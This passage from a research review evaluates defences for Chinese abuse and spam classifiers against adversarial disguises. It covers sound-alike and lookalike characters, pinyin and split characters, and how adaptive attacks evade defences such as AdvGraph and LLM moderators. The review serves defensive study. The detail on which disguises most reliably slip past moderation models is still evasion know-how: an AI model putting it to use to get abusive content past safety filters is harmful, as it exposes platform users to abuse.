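Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, show how much a change to the network alone can achieve. Their method, PURE, uses no lists of variants and no altered training texts. BERT produces one vector for each of the n pieces of a text, and these form the rows of a matrix X. PURE finds the direction v₁ that accounts for the largest share of the matrix, called the top principal component, and removes it from every row:

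X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ.

For example, if v₁ is (1, 0), the vectors (5, 1) and (6, −1) become (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their large first numbers made them look similar, and removing those leaves the second numbers, which differ. PURE then combines the vectors into one for the whole text, and the developer fine-tunes the model as usual.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues suspect that attacks exploit the dominant direction and that removing it therefore leaves fewer easy ways to change the label. The table shows BERT's accuracy on English film reviews.

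| Text | BERT | BERT with PURE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.09% | 90.88% |
| TextFooler | 6.32% | 30.37% |
| TextBugger | 30.37% | 47.17% |
| PWWS | 13.78% | 36.02% |

Four methods based on adversarial training, which mostly alter the vectors instead of the text during training, reached at most 12.63% under TextFooler. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also trained BERT on altered reviews, adding up to four for each original. Robustness improved at first, then levelled off below PURE's.

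The method did less for Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. Removing one component raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.66% to 9.06% but didn't help against the other two attacks. Removing three components raised accuracy under all three attacks, to 13.18% under TextFooler, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 93.47% to 91.16%.

PURE's gains on BERT are larger than the gain from RoChBert's graph alone, though the languages and attacks are too different for a direct comparison. PURE's results show that a network can become considerably harder to attack without learning anything about variants, so the random-graph test is more important and a Chinese version of PURE would be a useful baseline. That version might reduce the influence of an out-of-place character such as 樟 in 智樟, but it couldn't connect that character to 障. If the rest of the comment gave no sign of abuse,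 the classifier would still need to learn that connection from a graph, pretraining or altered training texts.

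## Attackers who know the defence

Every defence so far has made existing attack programs less successful. But an attacker who learns how a defence works can redesign the attack to get around it, and many defences for image classifiers have failed once researchers tried this.

### What a convincing test requires

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods from seven papers for detecting altered images. An attack on an image classifier usually searches for the change that minimises a loss, a number that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner wrote losses suited to each detector and defeated all ten. Many of the detectors also missed altered images from an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use. Hiding a defence's parameters didn't protect it either, because changes that fool one network often fool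 another, a property called transferability. Carlini and Wagner argue that a proposed defence isn't worth considering until its developers have tested it against an attack designed for it, and that this is only a first step towards showing that it is robust.

Adaptive tests then became standard practice, but developers often ran them badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. The developers of all thirteen had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful tuning to the defence. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also recommends designing them by hand.

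An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but must change a text by whole characters or words and keep it readable. The failures of image defences therefore don't prove that text defences will fail, but the lessons about testing still apply. The test attacker should be able to query the complete system. Testers should also study the defence and design an attack on whatever it relies on most. Since a real attacker can try several methods on one message, the test should count the defence as having failed on a text if any method succeeds.

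### TextBugger against AdvGraph

In their adaptive test, Li and colleagues ran TextBugger against all of AdvGraph. They used 1,000 correctly classified texts for each task and allowed at most four changes in about 40 characters. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Task | Classifier | No defence | Spelling corrector | AdvGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | CNN | 76.9% | 76.3% | 42.1% |
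| Spam | LSTM | 75.7% | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| Film comments | CNN | 70.3% | 67.3% | 43.0% |
| Film comments | LSTM | 75.9% | 71.6% | 40.3% |

The CNN's clean accuracy on spam was 92.8% with and without AdvGraph. AdvGraph therefore raised its accuracy under attack from 0.928 × (1 − 0.769) = 21.4% to 0.928 × (1 − 0.421) = 53.7%, a large improvement. The defended classifier still got almost half of the texts wrong under attack.

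With 1,000 texts, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about two points. The choice of texts could therefore explain most of the corrector's reductions, but AdvGraph's reductions of 27 to 37 points are far too large for that.

AdvGraph stopped many attacks, but those that still succeeded needed few extra word replacements. On spam, successful attacks on the CNN replaced an average of 1.99 words when it used AdvGraph and 1.63 when it did not. For the LSTM, the averages were 2.00 and 1.97.

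Li and colleagues examined the corrected texts and found that the corrector was itself vulnerable to the attack. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a corrector and classifier together, using four pretrained models and four datasets. With changes capped at 20% of the text, adding the corrector made TextBugger more successful in 15 of the 16 combinations, usually by a few points. This may be because a disguised character can lead the corrector to change its neighbours as well, so a single replacement does more damage.

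### What the AdvGraph test leaves out

TextBugger adapts to AdvGraph only through its queries and follows the same procedure against any defence. Tramèr and colleagues consider this kind of automatic adaptation inadequate.

An attack designed to evade AdvGraph would look for replacements that people can read but that the graph doesn't connect closely. Some must exist, because the graph's rules only roughly match what people hear and see. Keeping the graph secret wouldn't help much, since the paper describes the rules and anyone can look up a character's pinyin and shape. Li and colleagues don't report trying such an attack, so 42.1% is best treated as the minimum a determined attacker could achieve with the same number of changes.

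They also didn't test an attacker who has the classifier's parameters and can calculate which changes would do the most damage, instead of estimating them from queries. Platforms usually keep their parameters private, so a black-box test is a reasonable place to start, but an attacker could still develop altered texts on a similar classifier and try them on the target. Sharing one table of graph vectors among several classifiers might make this easier, because a replacement that exploits a gap in the graph could work against all of them.

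The test also provides little evidence about changes unrelated to sound or shape, which the graph doesn't cover. Li and colleagues don't list the replacements available to TextBugger, but they rated the altered texts by how closely they matched the originals in sound and shape, so TextBugger probably used mainly replacements of those two kinds.

### TextShield against old and new attacks

The TextShield study shows how much it matters whether the attacker can query the defence. Li and colleagues first tested the defence on texts altered to fool the undefended classifier, then ran TextBugger against the complete system.

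The table gives results for abuse detection with the CNN. TextBugger fooled the undefended classifier on 86.0% of texts, so the middle column shows each defence's failure rate on the old altered texts multiplied by 0.86. This makes the two columns roughly comparable, although the tests used different samples.

| Defence | Success with old altered texts | Success when attacking the whole system |
|---|---|---|
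| None | 86% | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector | about 64% | 83.0% |
| TextCorrector | about 80% | 78.6% |
| Sound and shape vectors | about 32% | 62.2% |
| Translation | about 19% | 37.5% |
| Translation and vectors | about 8% | 21.9% |

Attacks on the full TextShield system succeeded almost three times as often when TextBugger could query it. Pycorrector seemed to give some protection against adversarial texts made without querying the defended system, but almost none against texts made by querying it. TextShield still raised accuracy under attack from about 12% to 69%. In pornography detection, it reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 83.9% to 23.6%.

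These results depend on the attacker using the kinds of disguise the translation model was trained on. TextBugger made the same six kinds of change that Li and colleagues had used to create the model's training pairs. Words written in pinyin were still among the hardest for TextShield to handle, especially when the pinyin was misspelt, possibly because there are so many ways to misspell it.

Successful attacks on the full system also changed slightly fewer words on average than those on the undefended CNN (1.93 compared with 2.19). Li and colleagues found that these successes involved longer texts, which their models handle less well. An average over mostly short posts could therefore overstate how well TextShield would protect longer ones.

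They repeated the test on English film reviews, using only vectors for meaning and shape. TextBugger's success rate against the CNN fell from 88.0% to 26.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 75%. The method can therefore work in English, at least when the attacker makes the kinds of changes the developer expects.

For comparison, in 2020 TextBugger succeeded 81% to 94% of the time against commercial Chinese moderation services run by Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and NetEase. All four companies had claimed that their services could handle variants based on sound and shape. Li and colleagues, several of whom worked at Alibaba, were adding TextShield to that company's service at the time.

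### RoChBert's headline figures

The abstract of *RoChBert* reports that the defence lowers the success rates of unlimited and limited attacks by 59.43% and 39.33%. Both figures are in percentage points and come only from TextBugger attacks on BERT-wwm-ext, a Chinese BERT pretrained on extra text, using the DMSC film comments. TextBugger's success rate fell from 99.79% to 40.36% with no limit on changes, and from 69.31% to 29.98% with changes capped at 20% of the text.

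Zhang and colleagues tested each attack on 16 combinations of model and dataset. The table summarises how many percentage points RoChBert lowered the success rate by.

| Attack | Limit | Smallest reduction | Median | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | None | 13.9 | 39.2 | 75.8 |
| TextBugger | 20% | 11.7 | 25.5 | 42.9 |
| PWWS | None | −2.8 | 11.6 | 30.7 |
| PWWS | 20% | 10.2 | 16.4 | 36.0 |

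The headline figures are well above the medians for TextBugger and even further above those for PWWS. RoChBert had also trained on texts from the attack used in each test, which gave it an advantage.

### RoChBert against an attack it hasn't seen

For all four datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained RoChBert on TextBugger's texts and attacked it with PWWS. The table compares PWWS's success rates against ordinary BERT and this version of RoChBert.

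| Dataset | BERT, no limit | RoChBert, no limit | BERT, 20% limit | RoChBert, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 83.62% | 64.87% | 67.66% | 28.06% |
| DMSC | 76.70% | 63.20% | 61.06% | 27.27% |
| THUCNews | 81.31% | 81.08% | 25.64% | 6.95% |
| OCNLI | 58.68% | 43.80% | 42.29% | 30.55% |

The RoChBert paper says the success rates of both the limited and unlimited attacks "have decreased greatly", but on THUCNews the unlimited rate hardly changed. PWWS did have to alter more of each article. Its successful attacks replaced 62% of the characters when the model used RoChBert and 45% when it didn't, or about 116 and 84 characters in an article of average length. Few people could read either version. In the limited attack, RoChBert raised accuracy under attack from about 73% to 91%.

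The results are encouraging, but PWWS used the same replacements as TextBugger, at most 40 for each word. An attacker that used other kinds of replacement would be a harder test.

The THUCNews results also cast doubt on TextBugger as a measure of robustness. Without a limit, TextBugger succeeded on only 9.66% of articles against RoChBert trained on its texts, while replacing randomly chosen words succeeded on 79.86%. A program that chooses words by their effect on the classifier shouldn't do so much worse than one that chooses at random. TextBugger's search probably failed on many articles that were still vulnerable, so its low success rate exaggerates RoChBert's robustness. The largest reduction in the summary table, 75.8 points, also comes from TextBugger on THUCNews. With the 20% limit, TextBugger did better than random replacement, succeeding on 9.10% of articles compared with 1.22%.

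An attacker can try several programs on the same text. On the ChnSentiCorp reviews, with the 20% limit, TextBugger succeeded on 34.92% of texts against RoChBert trained on its texts, PWWS on 28.06% and random replacement on 3.48%. If all three ran on the same texts, an attacker who tried each in turn would succeed on between 34.9% and 66.5% of them, depending on how much the successes overlap. Accuracy under attack would then be between 32% and 62%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the overlap, which is needed to narrow these ranges.

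Attackers can also choose which part of the input to change. On OCNLI, RoChBert gave less protection when the attack altered the second sentence of each pair, which averages only 11 characters. Unlimited PWWS succeeded on 97.83% of pairs with RoChBert and 94.77% without it. With the 20% limit, it succeeded on 47.39% with RoChBert and 52.34% without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing even a few characters in such a short sentence has a large effect on the vectors. The limited attack on the first sentence succeeded only 29.73% of the time against RoChBert, so an attacker who knew this would change the second.

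### Proving that synonyms can't change the label

Tests can only show that particular attacks fail. Certified defences prove robustness, but only against a specified kind of change. Much of this work concerns synonyms, including two recent methods from one research group, presented in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026).

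Both methods give each word w a fixed set of synonyms, S(w). It contains up to eight words whose vectors are closest to that of w, provided they lie within a distance of 0.5. The permitted versions of a text x are all those in which each word either stays the same or becomes one of its listed synonyms. The aim is to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every permitted version x′,

where f is the classifier and y is the correct label. If every word in a 20-word sentence has eight synonyms, there are 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion. No program could check them all, so the proof has to cover them together.

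Bouri and Saoud do this by limiting how strongly the network's outputs can respond to its inputs. They calculate a number M_ij that is at least as large as the rate at which output i can change with input number j, for any input. If a replacement changes each input number by δ_j, then

|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

Suppose the correct label's score is 1.5 higher than the other label's, and this lead depends on only two input numbers. The lead changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the first number and by at most 1 for each unit of change in the second. If the listed synonyms change the two numbers by at most 0.3 and 0.4, the lead can fall by at most 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0. The correct label therefore keeps the higher score for every combination of listed synonyms.

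If the attacker uses a word outside the synonym set that changes the first number by 0.8, the lead could fall by as much as 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0. The proof then no longer guarantees the right label, though the classifier might still give it. The proof depends on the synonym set because the set determines how large each δ_j can be.

During training, a penalty on the sum of the M_ij makes the network less sensitive to its inputs. Bouri and colleagues add a second penalty on how quickly that sensitivity can change, and they add a corresponding term to the formula. The extra term can't strengthen the proof, because it only adds to a limit that already holds without it. Any benefit must come from the second penalty's effect on training.

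### The limits of a fixed set

Larger synonym sets would cover more attacks, but they would also increase the number of possible changes and make the proof harder to obtain. The network would then have to respond less to every word, including the ones that matter. This can reduce accuracy, as it does with an older method called interval bound propagation. This method calculates the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take for any permitted replacement, and trains the network to give the right label even in the worst case. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, it lowered an LSTM's clean accuracy on English film reviews from 89.1% to 77.6%.

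Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences unrealistically require the defender to know which synonyms the attacker will use. The same objection applies to their own guarantee, which also covers a fixed set. Both of their methods also handle only replacements that keep the number of words the same. In Chinese, a similar restriction would exclude split characters, inserted symbols and words typed out in pinyin.

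Their headline figures aren't proven guarantees either. Bouri and Saoud report "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on film reviews, but this matches the accuracy they measured under PSO, an attack that searches for combinations of synonyms. The 90.7% that Bouri and colleagues report for a CNN on Yahoo questions also matches a result under PSO. An attack that used other synonyms or a better search might lower both figures.

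The 90.7% also covers only questions that the CNN classified correctly before the attack. Its clean accuracy was 63.3%, so its accuracy under attack across all questions was about 57%. The 2025 method scored 67.3% under the same attack, apparently across all questions. If so, the newer method did about ten points better, although Bouri and colleagues report an improvement of 23.4 points.

Jones and colleagues' encodings for English typing errors offer a firmer guarantee, because their worst-case accuracy of 71.3% covers every permitted misspelling. But the guarantee also holds only for a fixed set of changes, which allows at most one internal typing error per word.

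An attacker can also obtain a valid certificate for a wrong label. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes Ghiasi and colleagues' attack on image classifiers, which makes changes that exceed the certified limit but are still hard to see. The defended system then misclassifies the altered image and certifies the result. The same could happen with text, because a certificate covers small changes to the text the system receives, not to the original. If someone disguises an insult with a variant outside the set, the system might label the comment harmless and correctly certify that no listed synonym would change that label.

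AdvGraph, RoChBert and TextShield offer no proofs of robustness, but a graph of similar characters could provide the fixed set of replacements that a proof needs, because each character's neighbours would be its permitted replacements. With 28 neighbours per character, as in RoChBert's graph, a 40-character text has about 56 billion versions with exactly four replacements, so a developer would still need a method that covers them all at once. The proof would hold only for variants in the graph, and the developer would have to repeat it after adding new ones.

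## Text disguised by real users, and large language models

TextBugger queries a classifier many times, which people who post spam and abuse can seldom do. They choose disguises they expect readers to understand, often ones already in circulation, so a defence may do better or worse against their disguises than against a program's. Platforms can also now use a large language model to judge whether a comment is abusive, an option AdvGraph's developers did not have in 2021. Such a model may already recognise the disguises because its training data includes so much informal Chinese.

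### AdvGraph and RoCBert on users' own disguises

Li and colleagues tested AdvGraph on 1,000 disguised spam advertisements and 1,000 disguised negative film comments from shopping platforms and social media. They checked by hand that each text contained at least one variant. The table shows the share of texts that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Texts | No defence | Spelling corrector | AdvGraph |
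|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Spam | 63.0% | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| CNN | Negative comments | 66.9% | 73.4% | 85.7% |
| LSTM | Spam | 61.8% | 74.3% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | Negative comments | 62.2% | 71.5% | 83.9% |

With AdvGraph, all four scores are within 2.5 points of the same classifier's accuracy on ordinary text. But the people who wrote these posts had never encountered AdvGraph, and spammers would probably change their disguises if a platform adopted it. When TextBugger could query the defended CNN, the CNN's accuracy on spam was only about 54%. The four scores are therefore a better guide to AdvGraph's first weeks in use than to its later performance.

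AdvGraph also helped the CNN catch more heavily disguised spam. The spam posts it caught averaged 1.23 variants without AdvGraph and 1.84 with it. If the defended CNN caught everything that the undefended one did, the 286 extra posts averaged about 3.2 variants.

Every text in the first set is spam and every text in the second is negative, so these scores, like TextShield's on disguised posts, measure detection but not false alarms. On ordinary comments, the CNN with AdvGraph scored 92.8%. If half of those comments were harmless, as in the full SpamAds collection, it flagged at most 14.4% of the harmless ones. Neither test measures how often it flags harmless comments that contain variants, such as typing errors and jokes.

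Su and colleagues tested RoCBert on messages from an online conversation platform. They labelled 50,000 messages and found 2,000 toxic ones, including abuse, pornography and junk advertising. Users had disguised 90% of the toxic messages. The researchers added 2,000 randomly chosen harmless messages, then used 80% of the texts for training and 10% for testing.

After fine-tuning, RoCBert had an F1 score of 86.42, and the next-best model of similar size scored 84.29. With only 400 test messages, the difference amounts to eight or nine messages and could easily be due to chance. RoCBert had led ChineseBERT by about 20 points on hotel and product reviews altered by Argot, but the models in that test had trained only on unaltered text. In this test, every model could learn from about 1,600 toxic messages, most of them disguised. Added knowledge seems to matter much less when a developer has many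 labelled examples of current disguises.

Random harmless messages probably contain few variants, so a model could get a high F1 score on this test by treating unusual characters as a sign of toxicity. The score would not show whether it had done so.

### Sound-alikes on RedNote

*ToxiCloakCN* was an early test of whether large language models can recognise disguised Chinese abuse. Programs generated the disguised text by replacing abusive words with sound-alikes or emoji. Guo, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Lost in Pronunciation* that such programs make simple, predictable substitutions, while real users are more inventive and often choose characters that sound only roughly like the originals.

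They therefore collected 500 comments from the social network RedNote in which users had replaced characters with something that sounds similar. Half the comments are offensive. The other half are harmless, with replacements made as jokes or by accident, so this test also measures how often a model wrongly flags harmless comments that contain replacements, which the AdvGraph and RoCBert tests don't measure.

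| Model | Offensive comments caught, of 250 | Harmless comments flagged, of 250 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 93 | 6 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 131 | 37 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, told to reason step by step | 101 | 20 | 0.545 |
| QwQ-32B | 143 | 34 | 0.670 |
| o3-mini | 136 | 19 | 0.672 |

The models rarely mistook a playful spelling for abuse, but they missed at least 40% of the offensive comments. Telling GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 to reason step by step made them miss more. One comment literally means "this building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "this idiot has gone crazy". With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4o gave a more orderly answer, but it wrote that the comment contained no offensive sound-alikes without considering how the words sounded.

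QwQ-32B and o3-mini, whose developers trained them to reason before answering, did somewhat better. They still missed 107 and 114 offensive comments.

Replacing one Chinese character with another was the most effective disguise. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.574 on comments disguised this way and 0.891 on comments that used Latin letters. A replacement character may form an ordinary word, so it can be harder to notice than Latin letters in a Chinese sentence. The comparison is rough because only 87 of the 500 comments used letters.

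### Eight kinds of disguise

In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of disguises on nine language models. They started with 2,533 toxic posts, used GPT-4o-mini to find the toxic words, and disguised those words automatically in eight ways. The disguises changed 28% of the characters on average. Four annotators rated the disguised texts for readability, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 3 out of 5.

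The table shows the share of toxic posts that the models detected when they received instructions in Chinese. The first column averages all nine models.

| Disguise | Nine models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 81.3% | 83.1% | 90.6% |
| Traditional characters | 89.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% | 94.9% |
| Full pinyin | 79.4% | 88.6% | 74.5% | 94.0% |
| Reordered characters | 77.5% | 79.5% | 63.8% | 89.9% |
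| Emoji | 73.6% | 73.3% | 59.4% | 90.2% |
| Characters split into parts | 69.4% | 74.2% | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| Lookalike characters | 69.3% | 66.5% | 59.6% | 85.9% |
| First letters of the pinyin | 56.5% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 79.1% |
| Sound-alike characters | 51.3% | 49.0% | 39.0% | 68.1% |

Sound-alike characters were the hardest disguise for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, which did very slightly worse on first letters. Traditional characters hardly worked as a disguise, and GPT-4o detected more posts with them than without. This makes sense because the models were trained on a lot of text from Taiwan and Hong Kong, and the sudden switch of script may itself be suspicious.

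The language of the instructions also had a large effect. With English instructions, GPT-4o's average detection rate over the eight disguises fell from 72.6% to 44.3%, although its rate on undisguised posts fell only from 81.3% to 77.3%. GPT-4o must therefore be able to recognise many disguises that it misses when instructed in English, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the necessary knowledge.

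### What a few examples do

Developers can show a language model a few disguised posts with the right labels, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues tried both with GPT-4o-mini. The last column of the table gives its false alarm rate on harmless posts.

| Method | Split characters | First letters | Emoji | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
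| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

According to the abstract, either fine-tuning a model or putting examples in its prompt may make it flag many normal posts. The false alarm rates support this only for fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3's false alarm rate rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%, while its detection of split characters rose from 56.0% to 81.8%.

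The difference matters when most comments are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments contain abuse disguised with split characters. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini would catch 59 and wrongly flag about 270 harmless comments. With examples in the prompt, it would catch 87 and wrongly flag about 395. After fine-tuning on ten examples, it would catch 98 but wrongly flag about 3,000.

Yang and colleagues also had people check whether the models interpreted the disguised words correctly. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini misinterpreted 73% of the split characters checked, 60% of the first letters and 30% of the emoji. It had often learned that such text was likely to be toxic without learning what it meant.

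A model with that habit may wrongly flag harmless comments that look disguised. In one of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned model flagged an emoji-filled comment praising someone for running five kilometres a day. If few of the harmless posts looked disguised, the false alarm rates in the table can't show how often the model makes this mistake.

### Twelve newer models on visual disguises

*SinoGlyphBench* tests more recent models, but only on split characters and lookalikes from other scripts. Its 980 posts come from three earlier collections, including those of Guo and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues. Two annotators identified 99.1% of the disguised characters when shown each one without context. Reading a whole post written this way is presumably harder.

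Each model classified every post as hostile to a group, abusive, harmless or too unclear to judge. It was given the original post and versions that disguised the words that determine the label, the remaining words, or both. Across 176,916 comparisons, the models kept 75.7% of the correct decisions they had made on the originals. The share of harmful posts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7.

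Disguising only the decisive words left 77.3% of the models' correct decisions unchanged. Disguising only the other words left 81.6% unchanged, and disguising both left 68.3%. The type of disguise made less difference overall, with 76.8% unchanged for split characters and 74.6% for lookalikes from other scripts.

Overall accuracy fell only from about 50% to 45%. About 12% of all decisions changed from right to wrong, but another 7% changed from wrong to right. Many of these changes may reflect uncertain judgements rather than a failure to read the text. Even the annotators' initial agreement on the labels was only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

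The next table covers a balanced subset of 157 posts, with both the decisive and the remaining words disguised. It shows the share of correct decisions that each model kept when it received the post as text or as an image. The researchers didn't test the DeepSeek models on images.

| Model | Text, split | Text, other scripts | Image, split | Image, other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
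| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5% | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 76.1% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.1% | 68.8% | 69.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 60.6% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
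| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 55.9% | 72.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 57.6% | 52.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept over 90% of its correct decisions in all four conditions, so a general language model can learn to read these disguises without a separate graph. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Intern-S2 Preview kept 82.0% of its correct decisions on split characters and Intern-S1-Pro only 51.9%, although the published version of the first has 35 billion parameters and that of the second has a trillion. Each percentage is based on about 100 decisions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but this one is too large for that.

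When the input was text, most models did worse on lookalikes from other scripts than on split characters. A Japanese symbol that looks like part of a Chinese character has an unrelated code, so the resemblance is missing from the input of a model that receives only codes. An image shows the resemblance, and with images the models did better on average on lookalikes than on split characters. But images also introduced new reading errors, and GPT-5.5 did worse on split characters as images than as text.

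The researchers also asked each model to copy the text, write down the intended message and then choose a label. In 24.8% of cases the first error was in copying, in 12.0% it was in recovering the message, and in 32.8% only the label was wrong. These shares depend on how closely the copied and recovered texts had to match the correct ones. Still, they suggest that knowledge of variants would leave many errors uncorrected, because the models often disagreed with the reference label even after recovering most of the message.

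About 45% of the labels on disguised posts were correct, but only 30.4% of answers were correct at all three steps. The models therefore chose the right label in about 15% of cases despite misreading the text or the message. Yang and colleagues found similar correct guesses in GPT-4o-mini.

### Supplying sound and shape to a language model

A developer can add knowledge of variants to a language model's prompt. Guo and colleagues converted each RedNote comment to pinyin without tones and told the model to consider both versions. GPT-4o then caught 125 of the 250 offensive comments, up from 109, and wrongly flagged nine harmless ones, up from six. Qwen2.5-32B caught 145, up from 131, and wrongly flagged 39, up from 37. F1 rose to 0.651 for GPT-4o and 0.668 for Qwen2.5-32B, which then nearly matched the two models trained to reason.

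This contradicts the earlier result from *ToxiCloakCN*, where pinyin lowered accuracy. The two studies used different posts and prompts, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Guo and colleagues tested pinyin on only two models, and the gain was 12 or 13 more correct answers out of 500. They didn't report giving pinyin to QwQ-32B or o3-mini, so we don't know whether it still helps a model that already reasons before answering.

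For shape, the *SinoGlyphBench* researchers compared three prompts. The first gave general instructions, the second warned that the text might contain disguises, and the third added examples of disguised characters to the warning. They tested the third prompt only on the two Intern models. With fully disguised text, the models' average retention of correct decisions was as follows:

| Prompt | Split characters | Other scripts |
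|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 67.0% | 54.8% |
| Warning | 78.0% | 63.0% |
| Warning and examples | 72.4% | 60.0% |

The warning helped more on its own than with the examples. This is evidence against adding a few examples to a prompt, but it is a weak test of external knowledge because the prompt explained only four characters, whereas a graph such as AdvGraph's has entries for thousands. A fairer test would look up each suspicious character in a post and give the model its likely originals, as CHANGE does for BERT.

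Across all twelve models, the warning raised average retention by only 1.0 point for split characters and 1.4 points for other scripts. GPT-5.5's retention rose more on fully disguised text from other scripts, from 66.7% to 76.8%.

Developers can also build the knowledge into a smaller model. *MMBERT* (2025) adds speech and images to a Chinese BERT to detect hate speech. The paper reports strong results on disguised posts and finds that speech contributed significantly to robustness. This fits the evidence that language models have more trouble with sound-based disguises than with other kinds.

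### Whether larger models make the defences unnecessary

The case for using large language models is strongest for visual disguises. AdvGraph cannot link two separate components, or a Japanese symbol, to the character they imitate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview handled both without task-specific training. A language model also processes the whole comment, so it can distinguish a reference to a camphor tree from an insult. GPT-4o flagged only six of the 250 harmless RedNote comments despite their odd spellings. Developers also don't have to maintain a graph or retrain a classifier for each task.

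Much of the remaining weakness may also come from how people use these models. Switching from English to Chinese instructions raised GPT-4o's detection rate by 28 points, about as much as AdvGraph added to the CNN's score on disguised spam. If better instructions or further training bring out what a model already knows, a graph would add little.

The case for keeping the added knowledge is strongest for pronunciation. Replacing characters with sound-alikes was the most effective disguise both in Yang and colleagues' tests and on RedNote, and adding pinyin improved both models that Guo and colleagues tested. Written Chinese gives a model little direct evidence of pronunciation, and BERT's vectors contained much more information about shape than about sound. In Ma and colleagues' tests, C2TU used a graph of sound-alikes to restore far more disguised words than GPT-4o did when prompted.

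AdvGraph works with a small CNN that a platform can run on every comment, while a large language model needs far more computation per comment. A platform might therefore use a small classifier with added knowledge for most comments and send only the doubtful ones to a larger model.

However, the tests of sound-alikes used models from 2024 and early 2025, and *SinoGlyphBench* tested newer models only on changes of shape. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success with split characters doesn't show that it would recognise an insult disguised by sound, as in the comment about a sheltered building. Running the newer models on the RedNote comments with and without pinyin would test this. If pinyin no longer improved their scores, there would be little reason to supply it, but if they gained about as much as GPT-4o did, that would mean more capable models still don't make full use of sound on their own.
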